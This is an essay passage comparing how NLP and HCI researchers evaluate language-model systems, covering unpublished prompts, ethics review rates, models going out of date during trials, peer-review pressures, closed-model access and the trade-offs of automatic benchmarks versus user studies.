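HCI researchers have different habits. Of the 153 CHI papers that Pang and colleagues reviewed, 91% acknowledged a limit on the validity of their research, most often because of who took part or where the study was set. Authors are expected to report limitations, and 95% of the papers had a section for them, so this doesn't show that HCI studies are unusually weak. Of the 15 papers that used a language model for research work, such as labelling social media posts, 14 tested the model's output experimentally.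 But 40% of the 146 papers that involved prompting a model didn't publish their prompts, so an NLP researcher who wanted to repeat one of those studies would have to guess them.

The fields also disagree about the value of qualitative findings, although NLP researchers rely on them more than their papers suggest. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents often or always read through generated texts themselves, but only 38% of those regularly followed a formal method. One interviewee read many samples and chose the model that seemed better overall. HCI researchers have systematic methods for this, so an NLP team could gain a lot from a colleague in HCI. Yet some of the HCI authors Felix Navarro and colleagues interviewed had also developed their prompts by looking over the outputs, and were reluctant to report it because it might seem unrigorous.

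Page limits discourage authors from including analyses of a system's errors, according to *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021). These analyses take up far more space than a table of scores, and authors can often get a paper accepted without them. The organisers of COLING 2018, an NLP conference, tried to encourage error analysis by asking reviewers about it and giving an award for the best one.

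### Ethics review, money and obsolete models

A study with participants usually needs approval from an ethics board, which few NLP researchers have had to seek. Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021), in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, searched papers for terms such as "review board" and "ethics committee". Researchers had sought approval for fewer than 0.8% of NLP papers since 2006, while about 35% of CHI papers from 2019 and 2020 mentioned these terms. Much of the difference comes from the kind of research, since over 65% of CHI papers include a user study. The figures don't measure how much time ethics review takes or how many projects it stops.

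Joint projects may need approval from several review boards. *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* (2021) points out that laws and institutional practices differ greatly between countries, and that some boards lack the expertise to judge whether a project is legal. It proposes a checklist for responsible data use that would set minimum expectations across NLP and be used alongside local review.

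Meanwhile, the model under test may become obsolete. The Oxford medical trial shows how quickly this can happen:

| Date | Event | Months since GPT-4o's release |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o, one of the three models in the trial | 0 |
| Between May 2024 and April 2025 | 1,298 people take part | 0–11 |
| April 2025 | The researchers release a first version of the paper | 11 |
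| February 2026 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the final version | 21 |

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) needed at most 11 months to set up the trial, collect the data and write the first version of *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Almost ten more months passed before the journal version appeared, so recruiting participants caused only part of the delay. In roughly the same period, the best models' time horizon, as METR measures it, grew more than tenfold. The early version let people read the results while the tested models were less out of date, though before the journal had accepted the paper.

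Pang and colleagues found that many HCI researchers also deal with obsolete models by designing systems so that another model can replace the original. Some suggested that a newer model would do as well or better. Replacing the model may keep the software useful, but the results of the user study still come from the old model. If people trusted its advice because it sounded hesitant, nobody knows whether they would trust a newer model that sounds more confident.

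Paying participants isn't always the largest expense. Felix Navarro and colleagues interviewed someone who had to run a technical comparison to get a paper accepted. It cost about $20,000, roughly six times the total base payments to ChatBench's participants. When Zhou and colleagues asked respondents which resources most limited their evaluations, 37% put the cost of crowdworkers in their top three, fewer than chose suitable datasets (59%), expert raters (50%) or the ability to release a system to users (42%).

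### Reviewers and careers

Authors write for the people who decide whether to publish their work. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 90% of academics said their evaluation was partly meant to report results in a paper, and 67% ranked existing standards and practices among the three things that guided them most. One interviewee said reviewers cared only about how many benchmarks a team had run. These answers help explain why a researcher who doubts a metric might still report it, since leaving it out could make the paper harder to compare with earlier ones.

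HCI authors feel the opposite pressure, to add technical evaluations to their user studies. Fourteen of those interviewed by Felix Navarro and colleagues thought that a paper about a system using a language model now needed both. Some had added a technical evaluation after the user study because reviewers asked for it. Such papers combine methods from both fields, but the technical evaluation came too late to affect the design of the system or the questions put to users.

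Ten interviewees described a clash between HCI and more technical fields. One recalled reviewing a paper with nothing new in its interaction design but a very extensive set of standard metrics. The reviewer suspected it had been recycled from an NLP conference but, as a junior researcher, was afraid to say so, and the paper was accepted. Others complained that reviewers dismissed systems as "LLM wrappers", meaning roughly that they added little to an existing model. Interviewees' definitions of the term ranged from any system that includes a language model to a boring chat interface. Five authors had learned to play down the language model in their titles and abstracts.

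This is evidence of how authors experience peer review, which may differ from how reviewers behave. People with bad experiences may have been more eager to take part, and the researchers obtained few actual reviews. One of the three researchers had also written a widely read blog post arguing that wrapper papers were hurting HCI. They tried to limit its effect by not using the word "wrapper" until an interviewee did.

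Software engineering researchers report similar difficulties. *Not real or too soft?* (Hyrynsalmi, Liebel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 73 of them about publishing interdisciplinary work, which included HCI for 30 and cognition or psychology for 22. Of the 20 who said they belonged to a marginalised group, 12 had received negative feedback from colleagues about their interdisciplinary focus, compared with 15 of the 51 who said they did not belong to one. Experienced researchers were less likely to change direction because of feedback, so discouragement may affect early-career researchers most. Fewer than a tenth of those invited by email responded, and the survey can't show whether equally good papers from within one field would have been easier to publish.

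There seems to be no evidence on hiring committees. A researcher could start by comparing the later careers of people who published in both NLP and HCI with those of people who published as much in only one.

Some editors and organisers have tried to make reviewing fairer. A senior researcher told Felix Navarro and colleagues about inviting machine learning experts to review HCI papers, asking them not to expect the level of rigour usual at their own conferences, and making sure HCI reviewers also took part. This seems better than leaving each paper to one field, but nobody has compared the resulting decisions with those of ordinary panels. Better advice may not be enough either, since *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of 20 years of criticism of how researchers evaluate generated text, found that improved methods were rarely widely adopted.

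### Access to models and users

Companies control many of the models that researchers study, as well as the records of how people use them. About 85% of the CHI papers in Pang and colleagues' review used or studied a closed GPT model. A company can change such a model during a study or withdraw it afterwards, and researchers usually can't inspect its training data.

Open models solve part of this problem, because a team can keep a copy and run it again years later. Several authors Felix Navarro and colleagues interviewed had tried open models and given up because they performed worse, needed more computing power or responded too slowly. Slow responses matter more in a user study than on a benchmark, since participants may become impatient and rate the whole system lower. Other authors chose open models anyway to protect users' privacy.

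Even an open model doesn't come with records of real use. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 46% of respondents working outside academia tested systems with users after release, compared with 12% of academics. Yet 89% of all respondents considered measures based on such use reliable. Academics can recruit participants for a trial, as the Oxford team did, but they can't easily learn what people ask a chatbot when no researcher is involved.

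Company researchers with access to these records still need to check whose behaviour the records show. One of Zhou and colleagues' interviewees said that user feedback came disproportionately from business customers. A survey methodologist could help correct for that, but only if the company shared information about its users.

### Who decides, and when

Collaborators may also join a project too late to influence it. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 47% of those who used crowdworkers often or always did so only for models that had first scored well on automatic metrics. Suppose a team builds ten versions of a university chatbot and shows raters only the three with the highest automatic scores. If students would have learned most from the fourth-ranked version, a psychologist who joined to help design the raters' questionnaire couldn't discover that by writing better questions or adding raters.

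The same survey suggests that respondents value expertise more than they use it. Most (87%) said that experts often or always contribute something ordinary crowdworkers can't, but only 25% reported seeking out expert judges. Some developers also gave little thought to users. Among the academics, 39% had no plans to release their system, and one interviewee usually tried not to think about users. That may be reasonable for a laboratory experiment, but it leaves little for an HCI researcher to study.

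Explaining things to collaborators also takes time. *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (Piorkowski, Park and colleagues, 2021) draws on ten interviews with four people at IBM who built AI systems for other departments. One spent two to three days preparing three slides on precision and recall. Afterwards, the audience understood the two measures better but still couldn't see what they meant for the business. Other collaborators expected every new version of a model to improve, as ordinary software tends to, and the developers had to persuade them that a lack of improvement didn't mean something was broken.

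In informal sessions, the IBM developers explained their models and the other departments explained their work. The developers used examples their audience already cared about, and one of them put the answers to recurring questions in a shared document. The developers thought these methods helped, though they described a lot of trial and error. Piorkowski and colleagues interviewed only the developers, so it's unclear whether the other departments agreed. Experts can lose influence even after everyone has understood each other, as Szymanski and colleagues saw when InstructAI's developers took over the grading.

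### The case for working apart

Some of this separation is sensible. A developer who wants to know whether yesterday's change broke something needs an answer today, and an automatic test can provide one, using the same questions and scoring every time. At ChatBench's rates, testing one new version a week with participants would cost $84,500 a year in base payments alone. If the benchmark ranks versions well enough for these routine checks, as Hardt argues benchmarks often do, a psychologist's time would be better spent on other work.

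Methods also don't always work outside the field that developed them. For example, personality questionnaires made for people can produce meaningless profiles of language models. One HCI author asked Felix Navarro and colleagues whether machine learning evaluations apply to what HCI researchers study. Another saw little point in a rigorous technical test of a component that the authors were already 95% confident was useful, and would have preferred to improve the user study. That objection is fair if the paper's main claim is about how people behave with a new interface, but not if the paper claims that the component gives safe medical advice.

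Low cooperation may therefore be partly a reasonable division of labour, and not only the result of the cause Michael and colleagues suggest, which is that researchers are unsure how to get useful results from another field. But the argument for automatic tests depends on someone having checked that they measure what matters for the task. Zhou and colleagues' respondents mostly accepted this in principle, and 69% thought that automatic metrics should often or always be judged by how well they agree with human evaluations. In practice, 57% often or always used metrics developed for a different task. Running a metric every day won't reveal whether it suits the task, and one that works for translation may be useless for judging a chatbot's advice.
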